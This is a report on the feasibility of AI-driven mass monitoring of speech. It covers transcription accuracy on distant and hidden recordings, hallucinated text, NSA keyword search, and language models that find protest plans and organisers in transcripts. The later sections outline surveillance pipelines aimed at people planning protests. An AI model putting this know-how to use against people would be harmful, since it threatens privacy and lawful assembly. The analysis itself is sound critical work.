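# Mass monitoring of speech with AI: transcription, language models and sentiment analysis

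## What does it take to monitor speech in bulk?

Mass monitoring of speech means recording or intercepting what large numbers of people say aloud, turning it into text, and using software to search or evaluate the text. Police forces and intelligence agencies have long been able to tap telephones and hide microphones in rooms, but the practice stayed small mostly because people had to listen to the recordings. An hour of recording took a person about an hour to hear, longer if it was in a foreign language, and most of what was said was of no interest to the agency.

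The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did not have enough linguists to review all the audio it collected. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2010) found that the FBI had not reviewed 1.2 million of the 4.8 million hours of audio it collected for counterterrorism and counterintelligence between fiscal years 2003 and 2008. The number of linguists fell from 1,338 in March 2005 to 1,298 in September 2008, and hiring a contract linguist took about 19 months. FBI policy required someone to review intercepted Al Qaeda audio within 12 hours, but an earlier audit, the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up*, found that 36 percent of the sessions forwarded to headquarters for translation in April 2004 had not even arrived within that time.

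The FBI disputed the size of the backlog. In a statement to a House subcommittee, the Department of Justice (2010) objected that the auditors had counted duplicate files as unreviewed, and it put the counterterrorism backlog at just over half of one percent of the audio collected since 2002. But it conceded that the FBI did not have the resources to hear all of the counterintelligence audio, which made up more than 80 percent of the audio in question. The FBI archived the audio it did not review in case later intelligence made it worth hearing, so software that could review speech would have had years of old recordings to process.

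Listening to chosen targets is still expensive. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, American judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, and where prosecutors reported costs, a wiretap cost $92,963 on average to install and monitor. The average wiretap ran for 47 days, so the cost was roughly $2,000 a day.

### Surveillance and spying

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, built an argument on this limit in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) and later published a footnoted version, *AI and Spying* (2026). He starts with the example of a private detective hired for surveillance, who reports where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought. A detective hired to spy plants a bug or taps the phone and reports what the person said.

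Computers made surveillance cheap because phones and card companies routinely log locations and purchases. Phone calls leave a similar record, which Schneier described in *In conversation*, an interview with the security company Malwarebytes, as whom you called, when and for how long. But spying on what people said stayed expensive because it was "limited by the need for human labor".

Schneier argues that AI removes the limit. A language model, meaning an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions about text a user supplies, can summarise an hour's meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. Whoever stores the conversations can also search past ones without a suspect in mind, to find out who discussed a given subject last month, who is planning to attend a protest, or who passes on whose instructions and therefore who runs an organisation.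 Schneier grants that the tools miss things and make mistakes, but replies that people do too, and that nobody can copy a human listener a million times. This reply is only half convincing, because a flaw in a widely used model recurs in every conversation it processes, while a careless linguist's mistakes affect only the calls that linguist handles.

Schneier offers no measurements, but others share his concern. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an earlier taxonomy of language-model risks that includes cheaper mass surveillance and a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech because they think someone may be watching. *Pay Attention to CTC* (2026), an engineering paper presenting software that recognises speech from sound and lip movements, lists mass surveillance and covert monitoring among the software's possible misuses.

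### One conversation, stage by stage

Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, built a system for audio from police body-worn cameras and tested it on eight public recordings, half of them from such cameras. In one passage of their hand-made transcripts, a speaker says "I think they're looking for us", and about a second later another answers "We are, yes". The table follows those words through a full monitoring system. Their system covers the stages from detection to transcription; the example entries from speaker recognition onward are hypothetical.

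| Stage | Takes in | Puts out | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Sound in a place, or a call on a line | An audio file | A few seconds of sound |
| Detection of speech | The audio file | Start and end times of speech | Seconds 0 to 2, then a moment at second 3 |
| Diarization | The audio and those times | An anonymous label for each stretch | Speaker 0, then Speaker 1 |
| Transcription | The audio and those times | Words, each with a time and a confidence score | The nine words |
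| Speaker recognition | Each voice, plus samples from known people | A name, or no match | Speaker 1 matches an officer; Speaker 0 matches nobody |
| Analysis of the text | The labelled transcript and an instruction | A summary, an answer or a score | Speaker 0 fears a search, and Speaker 1 confirms it |
| Storage | All of the above | A searchable archive | An analyst can find the exchange a year later |
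| Alert | A score and a threshold | A notice to a reviewer | "Possible fugitive" |
| Human action | The notice, the transcript and perhaps the audio | A decision | The reviewer dismisses it or opens a case |

Speech detection software estimates the probability that someone is talking at each instant. Vishnoi and colleagues join stretches of speech less than 150 milliseconds apart and discard any under 100 milliseconds as probable noise. They split long stretches where the probability is lowest, because their transcription software accepts at most 30 seconds at a time. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct. If the detector misses the brief "We are, yes", the later stages never receive it.

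Diarization identifies which speaker is talking in each stretch of a recording. The software turns each stretch into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then groups similar lists. In the example, merging the two voices would change the meaning, because the person who fears a search would also seem to be conducting it.

Speech recognition, or speech-to-text, turns the sound into written words. Its usual measure of quality is the word error rate,

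WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S counts wrong words, D missing words, I added words, and N the words actually spoken. Suppose the software writes "I think they're looking for a bus" and gets the reply right. It has replaced one word and added another, so the rate is 2/9, or 22 percent, and the fear has vanished from the text. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100 percent. Vishnoi and colleagues measured 32 percent on their recordings. Their program then gives each word to the speaker whose stretch overlaps it most in time.

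The transcript still has no names. OpenAI's *Build a Speaker-Aware Meeting Intelligence Pipeline with Audio Diarization* (2026), a guide for businesses, notes that "speaker_0" in one recording has no connection with "speaker_0" in the next. Naming the speakers requires speaker recognition, which compares each voice with samples from known people. The guide's pipeline accepts up to four sample clips, ideally of 2 to 10 seconds each.

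Raghav, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *The TCG CREST — RKMVERI Submission*, report the results of such a comparison. They were competing in a challenge, set by an Indian government centre that protects critical infrastructure, to build software that turns multilingual recordings into English text and identifies the speaker of each passage. Their program scores how alike two voices are. Stretches of speech from the one speaker they had enrolled scored mostly between 0.55 and 0.90, and other voices mostly between 0 and 0.25. The team set the cut-off at 0.3147, which is the same number of standard deviations from each group's average. The program accepted 100 of the enrolled speaker's 104 stretches, along with 7 from other people. An agency that compared every voice with thousands of samples would run a far greater risk of false matches.

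None of the programs described so far deals with what the words mean. Older systems used keyword search or classifiers. Keyword search flags recordings or transcripts that contain words from a fixed list. A classifier sorts items into fixed categories, usually after training on labelled examples. A keyword search for "police" and "arrest" finds nothing in the nine words, but an analyst can ask a language model in plain English to find anyone who thinks the authorities are after them. A related technique, sentiment analysis, rates words as positive, negative or neutral, or assigns them an attitude. Another, speech emotion recognition, estimates emotion from the sound of the voice rather than the words.

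The system sends an alert when a score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that it flagged correctly. OpenAI's recipe makes the model attach a quotation and a segment number to every risk or commitment it reports, so that another program can check that the quotation exists. It also sends the riskier results to a person. A monitoring agency can use the same technology without these checks.

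Errors in early steps carry through to later ones, and researchers have seen the language model at the end both repair and hide them. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two research competitions, notes that a model writing a summary can compensate for some wrong words and speaker labels. *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of meeting software, warns about models that correct transcripts before anyone reads them. When a transcript is poor enough, such a model summarizes it instead, without any indication that it has done so. A model can use context to restore a few lost words, but when most are missing it writes its own text, and a reviewer who sees only the clean output can't tell. A single model may also replace several of these steps. *A Unified Speech LLM for Diarization and Speech Recognition in Multilingual Conversations* (2025) describes one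 that turns sound into a transcript with speakers and times marked.

### The argument and where it can fail

The case for expecting mass listening comes down to four premises:

1. Microphones are widespread.
2. Transcription is cheap and good enough.
3. Language models can read transcripts on plain instructions.
4. Human labour therefore no longer limits listening.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. A microphone is useful only to someone who can access its audio. Schneier himself writes that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are always listening but that the conversations "just aren't being saved yet". Encryption can make even a lawful wiretap unreadable. In 2025, investigators encountered encryption in 296 federal wiretaps and could not decipher 269 of them.

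Transcription is easy to buy. OpenAI's transcription guide covers both finished recordings and live calls, and any developer with an account can use the service. The quality of the results depends on the audio. Raghav and colleagues built their whole system, including translation, mostly from ready-made models, and it got about 75 percent of the words wrong on recordings that mixed Hindi, English and Punjabi. They used a small model for the English, so the result doesn't show the limit of what software can do, but it does show that a team can have every stage running and still get nearly useless text.

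The closest comparison to using AI to read conversations is using it to watch camera footage. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, argued in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025) that nobody will pay officers to stand watch on every block, but that models that take instructions in everyday language could do it. He also reported that testers of one such product found some of its results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". Conversation presents its own difficulties, including jokes, quotation and private code.

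The premise about labour needs separate support, even though it seems to follow from the others, because people still have to check alerts and act on them. If software processes a million conversations a day and flags one in a thousand, people have a thousand alerts to check each day. An agency can avoid that work by acting on flags nobody has checked. It can also send no alerts, keep everything, and search the archive when it has a question, which takes very little labour and is closer to what Schneier describes.

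Even if all four premises hold, they show only that monitoring speech in bulk is feasible. Showing that someone does it takes separate evidence, such as contracts, court records or official statements. Vishnoi and colleagues ran their system on about 31 minutes of sound and list language-model analysis as future work. Schneier's 2026 article still discusses mass spying by governments in the future tense. Some organisations already analyse speech in bulk, but what they do has to be established case by case.

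### Three sources of audio

How well the premises hold depends heavily on where the sound comes from. Intercepting a call means tapping the line or the handset. The speaker is usually close to the microphone and there are few voices, which suits the software, but whoever is monitoring the call needs access to a network or a device and, in most democracies, legal authority.

Bulk monitoring can use recordings that were made for another purpose. A company records a sales call to keep track of what it promised, or a police officer's camera records a roadside stop as evidence. The monitoring begins when someone runs the file through new software. The recordings are already stored and accessible, so the obstacle is any rule or promise that limits their reuse. Sound quality varies widely, from a headset in a quiet office to a body-worn camera in wind and sirens.

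Ambient audio is sound that a microphone picks up from its surroundings, including the speech of people who are not using the device, such as a guest in a kitchen with a smart speaker or passengers in a car. Schneier's footnotes cite a car company that feeds passengers' conversations to Google's Gemini model, which sorts them by content and generates alerts meant to anticipate risky situations. Ambient audio captures the most people and gives them the least chance to notice or refuse. It is also the hardest to transcribe, because much of it is distant speech, recorded from across a room or street with echo, noise and several people speaking at once.

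## How well can software transcribe conversation caught by a distant microphone?

Distant speech is hard to transcribe partly because the sound is poor and partly because the software relies on what people usually say as well as on what the microphone picked up.

### From sound to words

Older recognisers had three parts, as Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*. The first matched the recording to speech sounds, the second matched those sounds to letters, and the third matched the letters to likely words and phrases. Modern recognisers do all of this with one neural network trained on years' worth of transcribed recordings. The network typically has an encoder, which turns short slices of sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers into text. Many decoders write one word fragment at a time, choosing each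 to fit both the sound and the text so far.

If a door slams over "police" in "I'll meet you at the police station", a careful typist would mark a gap. The decoder gets almost nothing from the sound, so it relies on the surrounding words and may well write "train". Using context this way usually helps, since the likely word is usually the right one. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes the decoder in Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, as a language model that works from the encoder's output. When the sound is weak or absent, the decoder still writes fluent text, based mainly on which words are likely to come next.

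Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for where in the network text can become disconnected from the sound. They skipped one encoder layer at a time in two speech recognisers of different designs. Skipping a middle layer changed little, but skipping the last one disrupted the output on nearly every recording. They present this as a precondition for invented text rather than a full explanation of it.

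### One small word

The word error rate treats all mistakes alike, whatever they do to the meaning. Harrington and colleagues illustrate this weakness with the sentence "I was at home". If the software writes "I was not at home", it has added one word to four:

WER = (0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 25 percent.

If software transcribes "I was at home" as "I was not at home", the word error rate is 25 percent. Writing "I was home" gives the same rate but does no harm. In a 1,000-word conversation with no other mistakes, the added "not" would raise the rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, although it turns an alibi into something like a confession. One recogniser made this kind of mistake in a test with real speech, turning "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that". *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues,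 2025) also notes that a missing negation can change the meaning, while missing filler words hardly matter.

### Clear speech

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known comparison of recognisers, a public ranking that averages each program's word error rate over short English clips from audiobooks, talks, podcasts, parliamentary speeches, earnings calls and meetings. In March 2026 the best average was 5.4 percent. Harrington and colleagues report that the top systems had reached about 4.4 percent by 25 November, with the best at around 2 percent on read speech and 5 to 12 percent on spontaneous speech. Anyone can download the model that led in March, so an organisation could get its accuracy without sending recordings to an outside company.

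The ranking overstates how well transcription would work in monitoring, because its main test uses clips of about 30 seconds or less and doesn't measure whether software can tell who is speaking. On longer recordings, the lowest average error rate in March was 7.3 percent, from a commercial service. The best downloadable model had an error rate of 9.7 percent.

### Dinner parties and meetings

The CHiME challenges, competitions covered by *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, use much harder recordings. Some are of dinner parties, where four friends cook, eat and wander between rooms for two hours or more while six four-microphone devices record them. Others are of office meetings, which last about six minutes and have four to eight participants, with a seven-microphone device on the table. In the seventh and eighth challenges, the best systems had error rates of about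 11 percent on the meetings but above 30 percent on the dinner parties, even though almost every team combined several recognisers.

These figures include more kinds of mistake than the leaderboard's do. The scoring program compares each speaker's words separately and does not match words that are too far apart in time. If the software credits Ben with a word that Anna said, the word is missing from Anna's transcript and extra in Ben's, so one mistake can count as two errors. When the CHiME reviewers randomly shuffled the speaker labels on perfect transcripts, the error rate was 114 percent, even though every word was still correct.

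In *Cross-Talk Speech Reduction, by Separation, for Separation*, Wang and Cornell (2026) have since cut the error rate for dinner-party conversation from the previous best of 33.5 percent to 28.5 percent. They trained software to isolate each voice, using recordings from microphones that diners wore at their ears as a guide to what each person said. After training, the software needs only the distant microphones.

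Their other results show where the remaining errors come from, though only roughly, because the scoring rules differ a little between tests. When Wang and Cornell supplied the true times at which each person spoke, the error rate fell from 28.5 to 19.5 percent. With those times supplied, cleaned-up sound from the microphones at the diners' ears gave 15 percent. So about 9 of the 28.5 points come from not knowing who spoke when, and only 4 or 5 from distance. The other 15 come from speech that is hard to transcribe even at the speaker's ear, because people mumble, interrupt and talk over each other.

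Few eavesdroppers would have 24 microphones in a house. With a single distant microphone and no clean-up of the sound, the error rate was 62.6 percent, even when the software was given the true speaking times, although Wang and Cornell used a weaker recogniser for that test. All these rates come from about five hours of sound recorded at only two parties.

Diarization, the step that works out who is speaking when, often goes wrong at the start by miscounting the people present. Many systems use its output to decide which voice to isolate, so if it merges two speakers or counts one who isn't there, the later steps go wrong too. One CHiME team tuned its software so closely to dinner parties that it found too many speakers in two-person interviews. In Wang and Cornell's comparison, another team's system had an error rate of 19.8 percent on the dinner parties when given the true speaking times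 and 44.8 percent when it used its own estimates. Someone monitoring a café or a living room would not know the number of speakers in advance either.

The most recent improvement has been in working out who is speaking. In *Nemotron 3 Diarization*, Medennikov, Park and colleagues (2026) present a model that can follow eight speakers, twice as many as its predecessor, and that was penalized in training for reporting people who weren't there. They tested it on live transcription from one distant microphone, with a delay of about a second. On the CHiME office meetings the error rate was 32 percent, against 51 percent with the older model and 26 percent with perfect speaker labels. On another collection of meetings the three figures were 21, 34 and 18 percent. In both cases the new model removed about four-fifths of the errors that perfect labels would have removed.

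Wearable devices show most clearly how transcription errors increase with the number of speakers. *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to transcribe Mandarin conversations recorded by four microphones in a pair of glasses. For two people talking in places such as restaurants, streets and cars, the best system got 5.2 percent of characters wrong. For meetings of three to eight people it got 28 percent wrong, and every other entry got at least 48 percent wrong. The average error rate across entries rose from 15.5 percent with three participants to 49 percent with five and more than 63 percent with six or more. People also talked over each other more in larger groups, with overlapping speech rising from about 4 percent of the time with three people to 28 percent with eight.

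| Recording | Microphones | Errors | Counts words given to the wrong speaker? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English clips, mostly clear speech | Various | 4.4% | No | Harrington and colleagues |
| Two people, Mandarin | Four, in glasses | 5.2% of characters | Yes | Gao and colleagues |
| Office meetings | Seven, on a table | About 11% | Yes | *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* |
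| Meetings of three to eight, Mandarin | Four, in glasses | 28% of characters | Yes | Gao and colleagues |
| Dinner parties | 24, around the home | 28.5% | Yes | Wang and Cornell |
| Office meetings, live | One, distant | 32% | Yes | Medennikov and colleagues |
| Dinner parties, no clean-up | One, distant | 62.6% | Speaking times supplied | Wang and Cornell |

A conversation between two people alone is therefore much easier to transcribe than a party. It is also more likely to include something the speakers want to keep private.

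### Mistakes that read well

Harrington and colleagues examined the kinds of errors in a fairly good transcript. They used about five minutes of speech from each of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, all with non-standard British accents. Each man had talked with a partner in a quiet room while wearing a microphone at his neck. CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to invent less text, transcribed the speech and made 1,341 errors, or around 10 percent of the transcripts.

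Wrong words made up 59 percent of the errors, missing words 37 percent and added words 4 percent. The researchers checked every wrong word by hand and found that 88.5 percent changed the original meaning. Some of those changes were slight, such as "didn't know" becoming "don't know". Others were absurd enough for a reader to notice the error, such as "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, becoming "good monkey".

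The more dangerous substitutions, about a quarter of the total, changed the meaning but fitted the sentence and sounded like the original words. There were roughly three for every minute of speech. The software transcribed a man talking about Urdu lessons in Bradford as saying "You can do it in Brazil". In seventeen places it swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, for example changing "both of us" to "both of you". It got "Leicester" right 8 times out of 13 and "Gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, once out of three. Names and pronouns are a small part of any conversation, but an investigator needs them to know who did what and where.

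The software also left out speech without marking the gap, in one case eleven seconds, or around 50 words. The researchers could not make out 69 passages even after repeated listening. The software supplied text for 57 of these and left out the other 12, again without marking the gap.

The study is small. CrisperWhisper was well behind the leaders in the March ranking, so a newer program might do better. But the researchers counted errors leniently. When the software wrote "some of us" for "summer's", they counted one error where the standard method would count three. They also made their reference transcripts by correcting the software's output, and found they had missed several mistakes on early passes despite their training in phonetics.

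### Text with no speech behind it

Researchers say a recogniser hallucinates when it writes words that correspond to nothing in the recording. Harrington and colleagues found only one case that came close, a sentence the software wrote twice. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues that found unsupported content in about 1 percent of Whisper transcripts. Roughly 38 percent of those cases involved potentially harmful or misleading statements. Unsupported content was more common in recordings with long pauses or weak voices.

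In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to check the output of seven recognisers against 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. Each recogniser invented text in 21 to 44 percent of the clips. An ordinary user would see far lower rates, because the team picked the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. The inventions were often stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay". But even for the recognisers whose inventions were mostly harmless, a language model judged that more than a quarter of the inventions seriously distorted the meaning.

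Some of the invented text appeared in transcripts with a word error rate of only about 6 percent, so a good overall score does not rule it out. The best automatic detector tested found 59 percent of the affected Whisper transcripts, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

A microphone left running in a room records long stretches without speech, which is when Whisper does worst. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tested it on 1,810 clips of silence, music and other sounds without speech, and all three OpenAI versions wrote text for every clip. In an earlier study, one of the same versions wrote text for 40 percent of a different set of clips. Published rates vary widely depending on what researchers count.

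An operator can reduce the problem by running speech detection first and sending only the speech to the recogniser. Retraining also helps. One of two versions of Whisper adapted for Malay produced text for only 9 percent of the clips of non-speech sounds other than music. But both were much more prone to another fault, repeating a word or phrase dozens of times.

### Hidden microphones, accents and smaller languages

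None of these tests used a secret recording. The CHiME diners wore microphones, and the people in the smart-glasses recordings had given consent. A recorder in a bag or behind a cupboard would probably get worse sound than a device on a table, so the 62.6 percent from a single dinner-party microphone may be a better guide to secret recordings than the 28.5 percent from 24 microphones. The 32 percent that Vishnoi and colleagues measured on recordings partly from police body-worn cameras is another rough guide. Listening to a poor recording again does not always settle what was said. Harrington and colleagues cite forensic audio research in which seeing a transcript first changed what people heard.

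In an earlier study, Harrington found that recognisers made more errors with West Yorkshire accents than with standard southern English ones. Most errors with the southern speakers were missing words, while most with the Yorkshire speakers were wrong words, such as "a bit of Giza" for "a bit of dessert". Researchers often blame a shortage of such voices in the training data. The 2026 study had no southern speakers for comparison, so it can't show how much of its 10 percent came from accent.

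There is much less evidence for most of the world's languages. Apart from English, the leaderboard covered five languages in March 2026 (German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese). The best system's error rate on them averaged 2.7 percent, but the speakers were reading aloud. Some recognisers accept far more languages, including one from Meta that accepts 1,676, but they don't necessarily transcribe them all well. Supporting more languages can also reduce accuracy. Srivastav and colleagues found that when the chip company NVIDIA expanded one of its recognisers from 4 languages to 25, its English error rate rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percent.

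The poor results of Raghav and colleagues suggest that software has even more trouble transcribing people who switch languages mid-conversation. The CHiME reviewers, whose own recordings were all in English, call for tests on such speech.

### Why a summary can survive a bad transcript

One result in the CHiME review counts against the evidence so far, which suggests that mass listening would produce a very unreliable record. The reviewers gave each team's transcripts of the office meetings to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, and asked for summaries of about 200 words that kept track of who said what. A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored the summaries against the true transcripts. Summaries from transcripts with error rates above 50 percent were roughly as good as those from the best transcripts, which had error rates of about 11 percent.

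One reason is that a 50 percent error rate on this measure need not mean that half the words are lost. A word attributed to the wrong speaker can count as two errors, so a transcript can score badly and still contain most of what people said. When the reviewers randomly deleted half the words of a perfect transcript, which also gave an error rate of about 50 percent, the summaries did get noticeably worse.

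The other reason is that people who discuss a subject for several minutes mention it many times. A summary needs only some of those mentions, while an exact quotation needs every word. The table assumes that each word is equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent.

| Share of words wrong | Chance that a ten-word sentence is entirely right | Chance that at least one of five mentions of a topic is right |
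|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| 28.5% | 3.5% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 97% |

Real errors are less evenly spread. Noise can wipe out a whole sentence, and an unfamiliar name may come out wrong every time, so the last column is too optimistic for names.

The smart-glasses competition showed a similar pattern. Teams also had to answer multiple-choice questions about the meetings, using models that worked from the sound itself rather than from a transcript alone. The best team answered 93 percent correctly. Another team, whose transcripts had 55 percent of the characters wrong, still answered 88 percent of the questions correctly. The models did best on questions about content and worst on questions that depended on the sound, such as identifying the speaker.

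The CHiME result has limits that matter for surveillance. The meetings were short and kept to a topic, with a professional actor guiding the conversation. The reviewers thought their other recordings, including the dinner parties, were too unstructured for the test. Before asking for summaries, the reviewers also matched the speaker labels to the real speakers as well as they could, which nobody could do with an unknown recording.

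The scoring also seems to have given little weight to who said what. The reviewers report an appreciable drop only for the transcripts from which they had deleted words, not for those in which they had only shuffled the speakers. Of the qualities they scored, factual consistency fell most clearly as transcription errors increased. Fluency hardly changed, so a reader could not tell from the writing which summaries came from bad transcripts.

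Poor transcripts may be good enough for screening. An agency that wants to know which of ten thousand recordings are about a planned strike can find many of them, because the subject will come up repeatedly. Evidence usually depends on a particular sentence and on who said it, so someone has to go back to the audio. Some screening has the same difficulty. Software can find conversations about the strike fairly easily, but it is harder to tell whether a particular person agreed to join, because that may depend on one short word, such as "not".

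## What can language models find in transcripts that keyword searches could not?

An agency with a large store of transcripts has to find the few conversations it wants. It can search for particular words, train a classifier to recognise one kind of conversation, or ask a language model a question. Word search has been in use the longest, and intelligence agencies have used it on recorded speech since at least 2004.

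### "Google for Voice"

Most of what the public knows about this comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave to journalists. The Intercept (2015) used them to report that the NSA could turn phone calls into rough transcripts and phonetic records that analysts could search. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006), an article in the agency's staff newsletter, SIDtoday, described the aim as "Google for Voice".

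The NSA introduced its first such tool, RHINEHART, as a prototype in 2004. It checked incoming calls against lists of words and could also search months of past calls. The newsletter suggested terms such as "detonator" and "hydrogen peroxide" for analysts tracking bombs. Persian-speaking analysts who searched for "negotiations" or "America" found a call in which an important Iranian target discussed the formation of the new Iraqi government.

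Phonetic search does not need a finished transcript. The software estimates which speech sounds occur at each moment of a recording. When an analyst types a word, the software converts it to sounds and looks for places where they probably occur in that order. This helps with unusual names and misspellings. One of the newsletter's search terms was "Musharaf", a misspelling of the name of Pakistan's president at the time, and an exact text search for it would miss every transcript that spelled his name correctly. *Comparing how Large Language Models perform against keyword-based searches*, a 2026 test of search tools for research data, found that the keyword tool returned nothing for any of 21 misspellings of "retail", while a tool based on a language model still found relevant datasets.

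The NSA planned to start using a larger system, VoiceRT, in Baghdad in September 2006. Its designers intended it to index a million pieces of intercepted audio a day. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)* (Picone, 2006) described work on phonetic search in more than 90 languages. The Intercept reported that the NSA replaced VoiceRT a few years later with a system apparently called SPIRITFIRE.

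SIDtoday's *SIGINTers Use Human Language Technology to Great Advantage* (2010) shows how much time a keyword search could save. In August 2010, Mexico City's emergency hotline received a bomb threat naming a car that turned out to belong to a US embassy official. Analysts searched more than 1,300 conversations from two days for "bomba", Spanish for bomb. The software returned 40 of them, and the third was a call by a Mexican security official investigating the threat. The search took less than four minutes. Without the software, all of the site's linguists might have needed most of a day.

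These are success stories from a staff newsletter, which gave no figures for the calls that searches missed. However, SIDtoday's *How Is Human Language Technology (HLT) Progressing?* (2011) reported that keyword search worked best in Spanish, that the agency had little training data for Pashto and Farsi, and that noisy radio recordings seriously reduced performance.

*SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009), a British report by the SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group, is much less favourable. It describes tests by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Security Service. On recordings of mostly Northern Irish speech, the best system had a word error rate of 60 percent even after training on similar material. GCHQ had found its unaided transcripts too inaccurate to have any value.

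GCHQ could reliably detect phone numbers that Caribbean drug smugglers read aloud, even though its speech recogniser had an error rate above 100 percent. It adjusted the part of the recogniser that predicts likely words so that it favoured digits. Finding a few expected words is much easier than transcribing everything someone says. But the method requires someone to know which words to expect, and GCHQ had trouble persuading analysts to suggest suitable ones.

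The Snowden documents describe what the NSA could do, but not how widely it did so. All the specific examples The Intercept found seem to have involved calls intercepted abroad. In a later article, it reported that nothing in the documents showed whether the NSA applied the technology to voice data from PRISM, a programme that collects communications from internet companies and picks up some Americans' conversations. Robert Litt, then the chief lawyer for the US intelligence community, would not acknowledge to The Intercept that the techniques existed.

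### A protest without the word

Suppose Nadia phones Tom and asks whether they are still on for Saturday. Tom says yes, noon by the fountain, same as last month, and adds that Jo wants everyone to leave their phones at home. Nadia says she'll bring the sheet they painted. They are going to a protest, but neither says "protest", "march", "rally" or "demonstration".

A search for those four words misses the call. An analyst could add "Saturday", "fountain" and "painted", but the search would then return calls about picnics, football and home decorating. Searching for "fountain" makes sense if the agency already knows from another source that protesters will meet there. A keyword list works much less well for finding out whether anyone is planning a protest at all.

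Language models can improve the keyword list. *InfiniSearch* (2026) tested this on a large document collection, where plain keywords found 69.6 percent of the documents relevant to a topic. Adding variants and related terms suggested by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised this to 85 percent, and three other models reached between 76 and 81 percent. But the loosely related terms were too broad to use alone, matching millions of documents when an average of 228 were relevant. Documents also tend to name their subject, whereas Nadia and Tom have no reason to name theirs because they both know what it is.

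### Training a classifier

A classifier replaces the agency's list of words with examples. People label a set of transcripts as being about joining a protest or not, and a program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. It can learn that a meeting place, a group and an instruction about phones often occur together in calls about protests, even when no single word identifies the subject.

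To catch Nadia and Tom, the agency would need labelled calls in which people avoid naming the event, and harmless calls that sound similar. Such private calls are hard to collect, and somebody has to find out what each one was really about.

Public posts are easier to come by. Pera and Aiello (2025), in *Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media*, trained classifiers to detect four levels of participation: recognising a shared problem, calling on others to act, saying that one intends to act, and reporting that one has acted. Nadia's call would count as an intention. The classifiers work across different causes, so a climate march and a rent strike don't need separate ones. For detecting participation they achieved a weighted F1 score of 0.71. F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of genuine cases that the software finds:

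F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If precision and recall were both 0.71, 29 of every 100 flagged posts would be false alarms, and the software would miss 29 of every 100 posts it should have flagged. The reported score is an average over categories, so these figures are only a rough guide. The posts also made the task easier, because the people writing them were often trying to tell strangers about their cause.

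The NSA also wanted to use each analyst's past choices as examples. Picone described software under development that would use them to predict which intercepts the analyst might want, much as Amazon predicts what a customer will buy. The analyst would arrive at work to find the five most promising intercepts at the top of the queue. Phillip Rogaway, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, told The Intercept that such methods might single people out with no explanation a human could understand, except that their speech resembled that of others whom analysts had found interesting.

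A classifier generally needs new labelled examples for each new question. One that recognises plans to protest can't identify who organised a protest unless someone trains it on examples of organising. An agency can't save much effort by labelling only a handful of examples, because training on so few gives unstable results, according to research cited in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026).

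### Asking in ordinary words

An analyst only has to instruct a language model to list every conversation in which people may be arranging to attend a demonstration, quote the words that suggest this, and give the most likely innocent explanation. The model has learned from its training text that protesters sometimes leave their phones at home to avoid tracking, and that people paint slogans on sheets. Neither detail proves much, but a conversation that mentions both is less likely to be about an ordinary outing such as a picnic.

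The analyst can also change the question without collecting new examples. Picone hoped in 2006 that analysts would be able to type "Where is the mayor of Baghdad?" and get a direct answer with links to the supporting documents. He also wanted to map social networks from the content of calls. Language models make both much easier to attempt.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so answering questions about a whole archive takes more than one step. One method is to have the model fill in the same form for each transcript, recording who spoke, what they planned, and who asked whom to do something. An ordinary database can then combine the forms. If six people in separate calls mention that Jo told them where to meet, Jo appears at the top of the list of people giving instructions, even if the agency has never recorded Jo's voice. A faster method is to search the archive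 first and give the model only the results, but the model can't find anything the search missed.

The table gives some follow-up questions about Saturday's protest.

| Question | What the model has to work out | How the answer could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who else is going? | Whether "the fountain" and "the usual place" in other calls mean the same event | Two unrelated groups meet at the same landmark |
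| Who gives instructions? | Who asked whom to do what, including requests that others passed on | Jo merely forwarded a message that someone else wrote |
| In whom does Tom confide? | In which calls he shares worries or secrets, and with whom | He saves his real secrets for people he meets in person |
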